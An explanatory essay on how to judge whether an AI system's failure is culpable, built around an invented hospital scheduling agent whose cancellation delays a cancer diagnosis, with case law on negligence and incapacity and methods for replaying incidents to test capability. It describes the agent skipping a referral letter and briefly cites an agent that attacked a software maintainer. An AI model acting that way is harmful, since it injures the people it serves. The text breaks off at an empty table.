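# Which AI failures are culpable, given what the system could do

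## What makes a failure culpable

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, a judge, regulator or incident reviewer has to decide whether the failure was culpable or unavoidable. A failure is culpable if someone deserves blame for it because they could and should have acted otherwise. It is unavoidable if no reasonable step open to the person or system under judgment would have prevented it. Lawyers and moral philosophers had human beings in mind when they developed the rules for making this distinction, and some of those rules fit software badly.

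In an invented case, a hospital uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to schedule outpatient appointments. When a clinic loses half its slots, the agent cancels eleven appointments, including one for a man whose family doctor had referred him urgently with suspected bowel cancer. The word "urgent" appears only on the referral letter, which the hospital has as a scanned fax. The agent rebooks him for nine weeks later, and by then the cancer has spread.

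Suppose the scan was unreadable. A reviewer later runs the same page through the agent fifty times, telling it to look for the urgency mark, and it never finds the mark. Careful tests before launch had shown no sign of the problem.

Or suppose the agent skipped the letter. It finds the mark in 48 of 50 runs when it is instructed to open the scan, but on that Tuesday it worked only from the diary entry.

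Or suppose the scan was unreadable, and the developer had written to the hospital in March to warn that the agent failed to detect the mark on about 3 in 100 urgent referrals sent by fax. The hospital receives 200 of these a month, so it could expect about six misses a month, but it filed the letter and changed nothing.

### Cause, fault, blame and payment

In every version of the story, the cancellation delayed the man's diagnosis, but that doesn't settle whether the failure was culpable. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect. It is doubtful that they deserve blame for it. A young child can also cause an outcome without being the sort of agent anyone could hold responsible.

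A party is at fault when its conduct falls short of the applicable standard. The hospital that ignored the warning is at fault, but on the facts given, the hospital with the unreadable scan is not. The skipped letter is a harder case because a human clerk who cancelled the appointment without opening the letter would plainly be at fault, but it is not obvious that a program can be. The fault may instead lie with whoever let the program cancel appointments unchecked.

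To blame someone for a failure is also to judge that they had a fair chance to meet the standard and have no good excuse for missing it. Writers on criminal law often don't distinguish fault from blame; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* uses "culpability" as a synonym for both moral fault and moral blameworthiness. In negligence cases, the two can differ. A booking manager on her second day, covering for two absent colleagues, may give patients less care than the law requires and still deserve very little blame.

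Liability to pay is different again, because it can arise without fault. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on the subject (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, deals only with harm that nobody intended. It does not bind any court, though Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive.

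According to the taskforce, an AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot itself be liable, and nobody can be vicariously liable for it as an employer is for a careless employee. A hospital, however, owes its patients a non-delegable duty, which it cannot shed by handing the work to someone else. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the taskforce's example of an NHS Trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. The Trust could have to compensate a patient for a fault in the tool even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the care that the Trust took on. Keeping the diary may or may not be equally integral. If it is, the hospital with the unreadable scan may have to pay although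 nobody there did anything wrong.

Some philosophers place answerability between blame and payment. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that a person who sets an agent to work is answerable for what it does, regardless of fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Being answerable in this sense means owing an explanation. That seems right for the hospital in every version of the case. The patient can fairly ask what happened and why, and "nobody was to blame" may be a true and complete answer.

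### Justification and excuse

An agent can admit to an act and still resist blame for it by offering a justification or an excuse. A justification is a reason why the act was right, all things considered. An excuse is a fact about the agent, such as inability or blameless ignorance, that removes the blame even though the act was wrong.

The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, starts from three answers to the question "Why did you hit him?" A man who says he was being strangled offers a justification, and one who says an afternoon of goading finally broke his temper offers an excuse. A man who says a new medicine left him with no idea what he was doing denies that he was responsible for his actions at all, which Gardner distinguishes from both justification and excuse. Infancy and insanity work as defences in the same way.

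Many writers also call that last answer an excuse, and this broad usage is convenient here because it covers inability. Gardner defines an excuse more narrowly, as a claim to have reacted reasonably, if mistakenly. His distinction matters for machines because "It was only software" is not such a claim. It resembles a plea of infancy, and if it succeeds, the scheduling agent needs no excuse and attention turns to the people around it.

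A reviewer should look for a justification before looking for an excuse. If the agent cancelled the man's appointment because the last slot had to go to a patient who was bleeding, the cancellation may have been correct, in which case no one needs to test whether the agent could read faxes. Sometimes it is unclear whether an action was justified or only excusable. Gardner mentions a fire engine that runs a red light on its way to a fire and causes a serious accident. The driver may have acted rightly given the emergency, or only understandably under pressure, and which of these is true may depend on details such as how fast he was going.

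Excuses also come in degrees, at least outside the criminal courts. A criminal court must convict or acquit and leaves partial excuses to sentencing, but an incident review can find that the new booking manager was partly excused.

### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of blame use the two conditions described in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). On this view, a person is responsible for an action only if they had adequate control over it (the control condition) and were suitably aware of what they were doing (the epistemic, or knowledge, condition). Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* lists philosophers who treat knowledge as part of control and others who deny that there is a distinct knowledge condition. This dispute makes little practical difference to a reviewer,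 who has to collect evidence on both control and knowledge either way.

When the scan is unreadable, the control condition is not met, because the agent could not have found the mark. According to a familiar rule, nobody has to do the impossible.

Knowledge is more complicated because a person might need to know several things. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes awareness of the action, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives, though some philosophers doubt that the last is required. Managers who had read the March letter were aware of all four: they knew that the agent was cancelling appointments based on faxes it sometimes misread, that a mistake could delay a cancer diagnosis, and that a clerk could check the faxes by hand.

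On the majority view, ignorance is an excuse only if it is itself blameless. In the entry's running example, John presses what he thinks is a light switch, but it starts a treadmill and breaks Mary's arm. His mistake would normally excuse him, but it may not if he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a conspicuous sign above the button. The March letter gave the hospital a similar warning, so ignorance may not excuse the hospital either.

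Philosophers disagree about whether the manager is directly to blame if she read the letter in March but had forgotten it by June. Some hold that direct blame requires conscious awareness at the time, so she has an excuse unless she is to blame for forgetting. Others also count beliefs that a person holds without attending to them, citing a babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. The second, stricter view looks better for organisations. A hospital has files, procedures and staff rather than a single mind that either holds a warning or doesn't, and excusing whatever nobody was thinking about would give hospitals an incentive not to read their post.

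What the two conditions, control and knowledge, require also depends on the purpose of the inquiry. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts two models. In a model based on intention and culpability, control means a free and voluntary choice, and knowledge means actual awareness of the facts. In one based on risk and negligence, control means having caused the damage, and knowledge requires only reasonable foreseeability. The manager who forgot might escape responsibility under the culpability model, but would find that much harder under the negligence model.

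### The elements of negligence

Negligence is failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances. Courts have split it into anything from two to five elements, according to the UBC Wiki, and four is the common count:

- Duty: the defendant owed the injured person a duty to take reasonable care.
- Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person in that position would have taken.
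- Causation: the breach brought about the harm, which usually means that the harm would not have happened without it.
- Foreseeable harm: a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have seen a real risk of harm of that kind.

A hospital case shows how these elements apply to an administrative error. In May 2010 an attacker struck Michael Darnley, aged 26, on the head, and a friend drove him to an accident and emergency department in Croydon. The receptionist told him that he would wait up to four or five hours, but a triage nurse would have seen him within about thirty minutes. He left after nineteen minutes, collapsed at home, and suffered permanent brain damage. The trial judge found that he would have stayed if he had been given the right information, and that earlier surgery would have given him a nearly full recovery. The judge also found it foreseeable that some patients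 leave when they expect a long wait, and that harm may follow.

Darnley still lost, both at trial and in the Court of Appeal, chiefly because the judges thought no duty covered what receptionists say about waiting times. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and found both a duty and a breach (Thomas, 2018, *Supreme Court rules that hospital receptionist owes a duty of care*). In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), Lord Lloyd-Jones reasoned that the hospital trust owed the duty, regardless of who passed on the information. He added that the skill expected of a receptionist bears on breach, and that the appeal judges had confused duty with breach when they relied on how busy emergency departments are.

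Everyone in that case was human, but if the duty is the trust's own, the trust has no obvious way to escape it by putting a scheduling agent at the front desk. The dispute would then be about whether the trust breached that duty. With the unreadable scan, a negligence claim probably fails on breach, since careful testing had found no problem. With the ignored warning, there is strong evidence of breach and of foreseeable harm, and the patient's main difficulty is proving causation, because he has to show that nine weeks made a difference to the cancer.

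### "The system could not do better"

A capability limit is the boundary of what a system can do reliably under stated conditions, even when it is set up to do its best. If the agent read the fax correctly only once in fifty tries, by luck, the fax would still be beyond its ability. An agent that can't reliably read faxed pages may still read clean ones reliably. The agent that skipped the letter was well within its limit. Its failure was one of propensity, which is what a system tends to do when it is capable of several courses of action.

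Suppose the reviewer establishes a true limit, with no successes in fifty fair attempts. Closing the file there would be a mistake, because the finding covers only one system, in one configuration, on one kind of page. The hospital and the developer could have taken precautions that didn't require a more capable agent. The hospital could have asked family doctors to send referrals electronically, or had a clerk read every fax before the agent could cancel anything. The developer could have made the agent stop and ask for help whenever a page was illegible.

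English law appears to take the same view. According to A&O Shearman's summary, the taskforce expects that a professional may be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model, failing to investigate it, or failing to test or validate its output. Mandagere adds that a court may ask whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. Any of these charges can succeed even if the system performed as well as it could.

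This argument applies only to precautions that a reasonable person would have taken, given what they knew at the time. With hindsight one can nearly always name a precaution that would have worked, so if that were enough, nearly every failure would count as avoidable. Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure difficult to predict. Having a clerk read all the faxes takes staff time, and before the March letter the hospital had no particular reason to spend it.

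### The order of questions

A reviewer can take the questions in this order:

1. What happened, and whose act or omission contributed to the harm?
2. Was that act wrong, or did the circumstances justify it?
3. Could the party under judgment have done otherwise, and what evidence shows it?
4. What would a suitable comparator, the person or system whose expected performance serves as the standard, have done in the same position?
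5. Would a reasonable person in that position, at that time, have foreseen a real risk of this kind of harm?
6. If the party could not have acted better, or did not know, did an earlier choice of its own bring that about?
7. How does the fault divide among those who had some?
8. Who has to pay, and what has to change?

Question 6 comes after the questions about ability and foresight because its answer can undo an excuse that they seemed to establish. The question of who pays comes last because strict liability may require payment from a party that was cleared on every earlier question.

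Each decision is judged separately, and an incident usually involves several. The hospital bought the agent in January, allowed it to cancel appointments without approval, and filed the March letter. The agent then cancelled the patient's appointment, and when he phoned in June, a clerk read him the new date off the screen. Even if the hospital took care in buying the agent, that doesn't excuse filing the letter, and carelessness with the letter doesn't make the clerk careless.

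For each decision, the reviewer asks every question about the system, its developer, its deployer (here, the hospital) and the user who relied on it (here, the clerk). The clerk had no access to the scanned letter, so the inquiry into her conduct probably stops at question 3. The developer's letter disclosed the misses, which counts in its favour but also proves that it knew about them. In the taskforce's radiology example, a developer may owe a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for users to detect. Fifty test runs are enough to settle the question of the agent's ability, but no number of runs shows whether it can know anything in the sense that blame requires.

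Going through all four parties also stops the inquiry from ending with the first one that has a good excuse. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, think that even after a full inquiry, some arrangements of people, systems and institutions leave no actor who can be held to account. They studied a case where OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had attacked a volunteer software maintainer and nobody could identify its operator. They tested the agent against twenty conditions that undermine accountability and detected seventeen. The hospital's case is much easier because the deployer is known and the March letter is in its files.

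## When inability excuses a person and when it does not

The principle philosophers call "ought implies can" holds that a person ought to do something only if they are able to do it. Under this principle, inability is an excuse. A clerk who can't read a blurred fax, for example, has no duty to read it and does nothing wrong by failing.

### Ought implies can

*Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (Bradley 2024) gives two main arguments for the rule that ought implies can. The first, from the philosopher R. M. Hare, concerns deliberation. A sailor whom a gale is driving onto the French coast cannot sensibly ask himself "Shall I land in France?", because nothing he decides will make any difference. Hare thought that if the sailor can't deliberate about landing, he can't ask whether he ought to land either. The second argument starts from excuses. Aurelia sees a man drowning, but sharks would attack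 her before she reached him. Few people would think morality requires her to swim out, and the rule seems to explain why.

The best-known objection concerns people who made themselves unable. Peter Vranas, who accepts the rule, imagines a student who promised a paper by 9 a.m. but went to the movies the night before instead of writing it. At 8:57 he tells his professor that he has no obligation to hand in the paper by nine because he can't. If that argument worked, anyone could escape a duty by making it impossible to perform.

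Ordinary speakers seem to side with the professor. *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which Adams has promised to meet a friend for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version, his car breaks down on the way. In the other, he decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45. The researchers asked participants whether it was still true at 11:45 that Adams ought to meet his friend at noon. When the car had broken down, 68% said no, but when he had stayed at home, 60% said yes, although they knew he couldn't get there. In a follow-up, answers about what a person ought to do correlated with answers about blame, but not significantly with answers about ability.

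In a separate study that Henne and colleagues cite, however, 80% of participants said that a man who was physically unable to collect a friend from the airport was still obliged to do so. Surveys like this are evidence of how people use the word "ought", but they can't establish when blame is fair.

Bradley's solution is that "ought" can be used to express an ideal, guide a decision, or assign praise or blame. Ideals don't depend on ability, so even incompetent teachers ought to explain things clearly. Guidance does, since there is no point in advising someone to do what they can't. Blame does too, unless the person is to blame for being unable. The student at the movies therefore has no excuse, while a student who has been in a coma for a month is fully excused.

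In an incident report, "should" can express an ideal, give guidance or make an accusation, and these uses are easy to confuse. Take the sentence "The agent should have caught the urgent referral". As an ideal for a booking service, it is true even if the scan was unreadable, and it is a good reason to change how referrals arrive. It is useless as guidance to an agent that can't read the page. As an accusation, it needs evidence that the agent could have found the urgent mark or that somebody was to blame for its inability to do so. A reviewer who confuses these uses may blame a clerk for falling short of an ideal, or leave a dangerous process unchanged because nobody was at fault.

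### Hart and Holmes

Careless people are usually physically able to take care, but it doesn't occur to them. Some criminal lawyers have concluded from this that punishing negligence means punishing people who are not at fault. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart disagreed. When someone breaks a vase and says "I just didn't think", most of us reply "But you should have thought", and Hart believed that this reply is usually justified.

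Hart's condition for punishing people is that they had normal physical and mental capacities for obeying the law, and a fair opportunity to use them. Greenberg quotes it in full in *‘But What Does that Say About Me?’*. The mental capacities include remembering what one has to do, thinking before acting, and telling a dangerous situation from a harmless one. Someone with these capacities could have taken care even if the risk never crossed his mind, but Hart would excuse someone who lacked them, because he could not have taken care. Lacey (2015) opens *Responsibility without Consciousness* with a passage in which Hart allows that examining a particular person may show that he could not have.

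Hart also gave examples of evidence of incapacity, such as a defective memory or a record of repeated instructions and punishments that had no effect. The reviewer's fifty runs of the unreadable fax were much the same kind of evidence.

Joseph Raz, whom Hart taught, drew the boundary slightly differently. He held people responsible for lapses within their "domain of secure competence", meaning the things they can do easily. A driver who forgets to check his brakes and hits the car in front is responsible for the collision, but he would not be if the onset of dementia had made remembering a superhuman effort. Raz's boundary resembles a capability limit, since both depend on what a person or system can do reliably.

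Greenberg thinks both accounts leave something out, and develops an objection from the criminal lawyer Andrew Simester. Capacity explains why a person could have done better, but not why the failure reflects badly on them. A clerk who has read 10,000 referral letters with care and overlooks one plainly had the capacity to catch it, yet the slip may not reflect how much she cares for patients. Greenberg concludes that blame requires capacity together with ill will or too little good will. That seems right, and it distinguishes the clerk from managers who read a warning about six missed referrals a month and put it in a file.

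Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, had made the opposite case in 1881, mainly about civil claims for compensation. He argued for an objective standard, one that is not lowered to match a particular person's weaknesses. One of his reasons was that nobody can measure another person's powers and limits precisely enough to build a rule on them, but he put more weight on what people owe each other when they live side by side. A man who is born hasty and clumsy may deserve allowances in heaven, Holmes wrote, but his accidents harm his neighbours as much as if he had been careless. They are entitled to expect ordinary care from him, and if he can't manage it, he must pay for the harm.

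Hart's condition protects people from punishment for what they could not help, while Holmes's standard protects everyone else, who can't check a stranger's abilities in advance. The two conflict less than they appear to, because a conviction condemns a person, whereas an award of damages only moves a loss, often onto an insurer. An incident review that criticises named individuals is closer to the condemnation that worried Hart, even if no court is involved.

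Holmes also made exceptions. He would not hold a blind man liable for failing to see, but he expected the man to take his blindness into account when deciding what to do. He accepted a lower standard for very young children, and he thought that pronounced insanity should excuse a person if it plainly left them unable to comply.

### How courts divide the ground

English courts have mostly taken the same view as Holmes. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), Menlove had built a haystack near the edge of his land. He was warned several times over five weeks that it was dangerous, and replied that he would chance it. The hay caught fire, and the fire destroyed two of Vaughan's cottages. Menlove's lawyers argued that the jury should have asked only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement, since it was not his fault if he lacked the highest intelligence. The judges rejected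 this argument. They reasoned that individual judgement varies as much as the length of people's feet, so a test that varied with it would be no rule at all. They required Menlove to show the caution of a man of ordinary prudence.

The case is a weaker test of real incapacity than its fame suggests, because a man who hears a warning several times and decides to take the chance has probably understood it.

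Lavinia Weston's difficulty was more genuine. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), she was learning to drive in her husband's car, and Eric Nettleship had agreed to teach her after checking the insurance. During a lesson she lost control and crashed, injuring him. She argued that he knew she was a beginner and could not expect her to drive like an experienced motorist. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of an experienced motorist, but halved his damages because he had shared control of the car.

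The judges gave two reasons for holding a learner to the general standard. According to Will Malcomson's *Nettleship v Weston*, Lord Justice Megaw preferred the certainty of that standard to "the vagaries of a fluctuating standard". If a learner owed less care to people who knew she was a learner, an inexperienced doctor would owe less to a patient who knew about the inexperience. Lord Denning said the learner was not morally at fault, but was liable because she was insured and the risk ought to fall on her. PolyU's *Nettleship v Weston 1971 (CA)* applies the rule to health care, where junior and student practitioners must reach the minimum competence that patient safety requires. This is why a booking manager on her second day can be negligent in law even though she is hardly to blame.

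Courts judge children more leniently. In *Mullin v Richards* (1998), two fifteen-year-old girls were fencing with plastic rulers when one ruler snapped and a fragment blinded one of the girls in one eye. The Court of Appeal asked what an ordinary fifteen-year-old would have foreseen, and found no negligence. Courts make a similar allowance when the child is the victim. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a thirteen-year-old girl got off a school minibus at dusk and crossed the road behind it into the path of a car. The trial judge attributed 90% of the responsibility to her, an appeal court reduced this to 70%, and the Supreme Court reduced it to 50%. Lord Reed said that a thirteen-year-old won't necessarily have an adult's judgement and self-control.

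According to Pullar (2019), courts treat children and adults differently because judges regard limited foresight as an objective characteristic of childhood, but poor judgement in an adult as that person's own peculiarity. Holmes's allowance for blind people has a similar basis, since anyone can recognise blindness and no amount of effort would enable a blind person to take precautions that require sight.

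It is harder to decide whether a hidden illness excuses a person. In *Mansfield and Another v Weetabix Limited and Another* (1997), a lorry driver named Terence Tarleton failed to take a bend and crashed into the Mansfields' shop. He didn't know that he had a malignant insulinoma, a tumour that had lowered his blood sugar and left his brain short of glucose. The trial judge found him negligent, which made his employer liable for the damage, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. According to E-lawresources' *Mansfield v Weetabix*, Lord Justice Leggatt compared Tarleton with a competent driver who is unaware that illness may be affecting his driving. Leggatt said that ignoring the illness would impose strict liability.

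Tarleton's disability came on gradually, and he had already had two minor incidents that day, but the court accepted that he could not reasonably have known of it. The result would have been different if he had known, because a driver who sets out knowing that he may black out makes a culpable choice before he loses control. An American court held this of a man with epilepsy in *People v Decina* (1956).

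*Dunnage v Randall* (2015) is the most troubling of these cases. UK Human Rights Blog's *How mad must you be, not to be responsible for your actions?* (2015) describes how a man called Vince arrived at his nephew's home during a florid episode of paranoid schizophrenia. He said he was going to fetch a magazine from his car, but came back with a petrol can and a lighter. The nephew tried to grab the lighter, and petrol splashed over him before Vince lit it. Vince died. The nephew jumped from a balcony and survived with serious burns. He claimed against Vince's estate and his household insurer. The policy covered only accidental injury, as 12KBW's *Dunnage v (1) Randall (2) UK Insurance Limited* explains, so the nephew had to show that Vince had been negligent but had not meant to hurt him.

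The trial judge held that Vince had not acted voluntarily and so owed no duty of care. The Court of Appeal allowed the nephew's appeal. New Law Journal's *Negligence* (2015) reports the holding that a defendant impaired by a medical problem remains liable for injuries he carelessly causes, unless the problem entirely eliminated his responsibility. Lord Justice Vos observed that a person who acts irrationally is still acting. Lady Justice Arden conceded that this might be a hard case. UK Human Rights Blog reports that she regarded liability as a condition of Vince's "being able to move freely within society" despite his illness.

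Pullar argues that the court could not consistently hold Vince liable after excusing Tarleton. Neither man could control himself as an ordinary person would, and neither had made a blameworthy choice. The judges in *Dunnage* denied drawing a line between physical and mental illness, but Pullar finds no other real difference between the two men. Pullar wants Parliament to let judges excuse some mentally ill defendants.

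If fault is the test, he is right. Insurance doesn't reconcile the decisions either. It helps explain why the judges were willing to find Weston liable, and perhaps Vince, but the Mansfields lost even though the law requires drivers to carry insurance against injuring others.

In these decisions, courts excuse inability in two kinds of case. They lower the standard for a recognisable class of people, such as children, for whom they can set a common measure. They also excuse an individual whose illness takes away effective control, if he had no reason to suspect he was ill. They don't excuse poor judgement, inexperience or partial mental impairment, even when the person couldn't help it.

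### What carries over to AI systems

Many of the reasons for leniency towards people depend on facts about human life that don't apply to software. Nobody chooses to be thirteen, and Tarleton did not choose his tumour, but developers choose how to train and test a system and what work to sell it for, and a hospital chooses which documents its agent may act on. Not every limit is chosen. A developer often can't predict exactly what a system will be bad at, and no one decided that the scheduling agent should be unable to read faxes. But someone did decide to let it cancel appointments based on faxes, and we should ask about that decision, just as the professor could ask the student about his evening at the movies.

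People also can't withdraw from ordinary life. Keeping Vince away from others because he might one day become dangerous would have been harsh, and a society that won't do that has to tolerate some risk. But a hospital can take an agent off faxed referrals without depriving anyone of liberty. Arden's remark about the price of moving freely applies more strongly here, since the hospital benefits from the agent's work and can give it up at any time.

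The allowance for children is also justified because they have to learn among other people, and every adult once had the same allowance. An agent, by contrast, can practise on last year's referrals with no patient at risk. Even if it did have to learn on the job, it is hard to see why its makers should expect an allowance when the court made none for Weston, who had to learn on public roads.

Holmes's practical reason for ignoring individual weakness was that judges could not measure it. They could not measure Menlove's intelligence, but a reviewer can measure what an agent does with a fax. This does not justify fitting the legal standard to each system's measured ability, because a limit that someone can measure is also one that someone can know about beforehand, and Tarleton's excuse was that he could not have known. A hospital that first tried the agent on 150 old referrals with known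 urgency marks would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one miss, assuming the miss rate in the developer's letter and that misses are independent. Tarleton had no comparable check available on the morning of the crash.

The excuse stops applying sooner when many hospitals use copies of the same agent. If forty hospitals like this one use it, they can expect 240 misses a month between them, at six each. The first few may be as blameless as Tarleton's crash. But once one hospital has traced a miss to the fax problem and told the developer, the developer can warn the other thirty-nine the same day, and none of them can then say that it didn't know. Human incapacities aren't copied from person to person in this way, so the discovery of Tarleton's tumour gave other drivers no reason to doubt their own health.

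Tarleton's excuse still holds for a limit that careful testing did not reveal and that nobody had reason to suspect. The excuse applies to the developer and the hospital, who are the ones able to know or not know about such a limit. Whether the agent itself can deserve an excuse depends on whether it can deserve blame at all, which is a separate question.

The excuses also still apply to the people who work alongside the system. A reviewer used to rejecting "it couldn't do any better" as an excuse for software may start rejecting it for people too. If the hospital gives a clerk ninety seconds to check each of the agent's decisions, and a proper check takes four minutes, she lacks the fair opportunity that Hart thought essential. The criticism should go to the hospital, which set the time limit.

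### The case for keeping some leniency

A better argument for going easy on AI systems is that if courts and regulators treat every system failure as culpable but still forgive many human errors, hospitals may go back to relying on people even where a system would be safer.

Suppose that the hospital's clerks missed 10 of the 200 urgent faxes each month before it bought the agent, that the agent misses 6, and that each miss does £20,000 of harm on average. If courts find fault in one in five of the clerks' misses, the hospital pays for two a month, or £40,000. If they find fault in every miss by the agent, the hospital pays £120,000. Returning to the clerks would save the hospital £80,000 a month, but four more patients a month would have their urgent referrals missed.

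This argument is serious, and it supports the conclusion that a miss by the agent should not count as culpable merely because a machine made it. But it doesn't excuse the hospital for ignoring an easy precaution. After the developer's March letter, the hospital could have kept the agent and had a clerk glance at every urgent fax, instead of choosing between the agent and the clerks. At two minutes each, checking 200 faxes takes less than seven hours a month. If the clerk caught five of the six monthly misses, the hospital would have to justify not preventing those five, and it could not do so by pointing out that its old system was worse.

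Averages can also hide who bears the risk. The agent may do better than the clerks overall but worse for patients whose doctors send poor copies, perhaps because those surgeries are short of money. These patients gain little from the improvement elsewhere, and a hospital that relies on its overall record should have to show that it looked for groups like theirs.

If developers can no longer claim they didn't know about a system's limit once they have measured it, they have a reason not to measure it. Courts can remove most of this incentive by asking what a developer should have known as well as what it knew, so that failing to test offers no protection. Some leniency still makes sense for a developer that finds a problem late, through honest testing, and reports it at once. It could cover failures before the discovery if earlier testing was reasonable, but not those that continue after everyone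 has had time to act on the report.

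## Testing what the system could have done

One failure is poor evidence of what a system can do. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may fail a single test item because of a random slip, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that marks the answer. People make random mistakes too, but a reviewer can test software repeatedly in the same situation. The scheduling agent can be given the same fax 200 times, whereas Terence Tarleton's drive could not be repeated to see whether he would crash again.

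### General and specific ability

"It could have read the letter" has two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates the difference with two equally well-trained tennis players. One stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball, and nothing prevents her from serving. The other is miles from a court and has no racquet. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the specific ability, because she is in a position to serve now.

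An AI system has general ability if it usually manages tasks of a given kind, and specific ability if it could have managed a particular task with the inputs, tools and time it had. An agent that reads 96% of referral letters has the general ability to read them, but if the hospital's document server was down when it needed to read one, the agent had no specific ability to read that letter. Whether that failure can be excused depends on the agent's specific ability, although the hospital relied on its general ability when buying it.

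It is hard to establish that an agent had an ability it did not use. The traditional answer, called the conditional analysis, is that being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. This has well-known counterexamples. When a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, nobody concludes that she can't sink easy putts. Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to small red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but he can't bring himself to choose to, so he seems unable to take one even though he passes the test.

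The golfer example shows why a reviewer should count successes over many attempts. On Jaster's definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy simplifies it, an agent has an ability if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which it intends to. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose something similar for software. They say a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", but they put "tried" in quotation marks and treat models as non-agents. Either way, a reviewer can't observe an agent trying, but can give it clear instructions and suitable tools and see what it does.

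Lehrer's example shows how that method can mislead. Suppose the agent opens the scan only when given a peculiar phrase that no hospital would think to write. In one sense the agent could have read the letter, but the hospital had no practical way to make it do so. A fair test uses instructions that a competent deployer might have written before the incident and that don't give away the answer. "Look for the urgency mark in the top right corner" fails that standard if nobody knew about the mark on the day of the incident. Results from stranger prompts are worth recording separately, since they may bear on what the developer could have done.

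The reviewer also has to decide what counts as "the system". Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function, and treat the prompts and software around it as background conditions. They regard this as largely a convention, and suggest that whatever stays fixed across all the tests should count as part of the model. In an incident review, the prompts, tools and permissions belong to the system under test, because the hospital deployed them all. The model may be able to read faxes even if the hospital's agent can't, for instance because someone configured the agent to shrink every scan to save storage.

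### Replaying the incident

The accuracy of a replay depends on the records of the original incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that an incident report give the exact version of the model and system. The report should also give settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the random seed, the number from which its random choices start. The paper also recommends that developers and deployers keep complete inputs and outputs, a log of changes between versions, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it.

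They also note that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If nobody noticed the mistake until the man's new appointment nine weeks later, a 30-day log would have been deleted about a month earlier. A hospital that lets an agent cancel appointments therefore needs its own copies of what the agent received and did.

With the records in hand, the reviewer can proceed as follows:

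1. Restore the version, prompt, tools and context of that Tuesday, including the diary and the scanned letter.
2. Run the agent many times against a copy of the booking system, and count the runs that avoid the harm.
3. Change one condition, such as the quality of the scan or the wording of the instruction, then restore it before changing another.
4. Try better instructions and tools, for example an order to open every referral letter, or separate software for reading faxes.
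5. Compare the results with the developer's and the hospital's earlier tests.

Changing one condition at a time can show what made the difference. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail. The agent should act in one and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair. The hospital's reviewer can likewise replay the letter with and without its urgency mark. If the agent keeps the appointment both times, the mark didn't affect its decision.

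Testing one step of a longer job requires a different kind of change, to the results of the earlier steps. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, measures a step under three conditions: with the system's own earlier results, with correct results supplied by the tester, and with false ones. Suppose the scheduling agent keeps the man's appointment in 40% of runs when it relies on its own reading, 98% when given the correct reading, "urgent", and 5% when given a false one. The agent then decides well enough but reads badly. If the rate had stayed at 40% with the correct reading, a better scanner would not have saved the appointment.

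### What the counts support

Suppose the reviewer runs 200 replays in the original set-up and 188 avoid the harm. The success rate is 94%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 96.5%. The method used to calculate such intervals captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. The failure on the Tuesday now looks like the missed putt, because the agent could have kept the appointment and usually would have.

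If none of the 200 replays avoids the harm, the true success rate is probably below 1.5%. When the success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a value of *p* close to 3/*n*, and 3/200 is 1.5%. Fifty failed runs would only rule out success rates above about 6%, but a 6% success rate is still far from reliable, so the fifty runs of the unreadable fax were enough.

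Small differences between set-ups take more runs to establish. If a new prompt raises the count from 188 to 194, the improvement may be real, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven even if the prompt had no effect. The reviewer should not claim from this result that a better prompt would have saved the patient.

The interval also covers only random variation between runs. Replaying one faxed letter two hundred times gives a good estimate of the agent's specific ability with that letter, but very little information about how it would handle letters from another surgery. To estimate general ability, the reviewer needs to test it on many different letters.

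### Sorting the failure

The replays separate four kinds of failure, which need different responses. The figures below are invented results for the hospital's agent, out of 200 runs in each set-up.

| What the replays show | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
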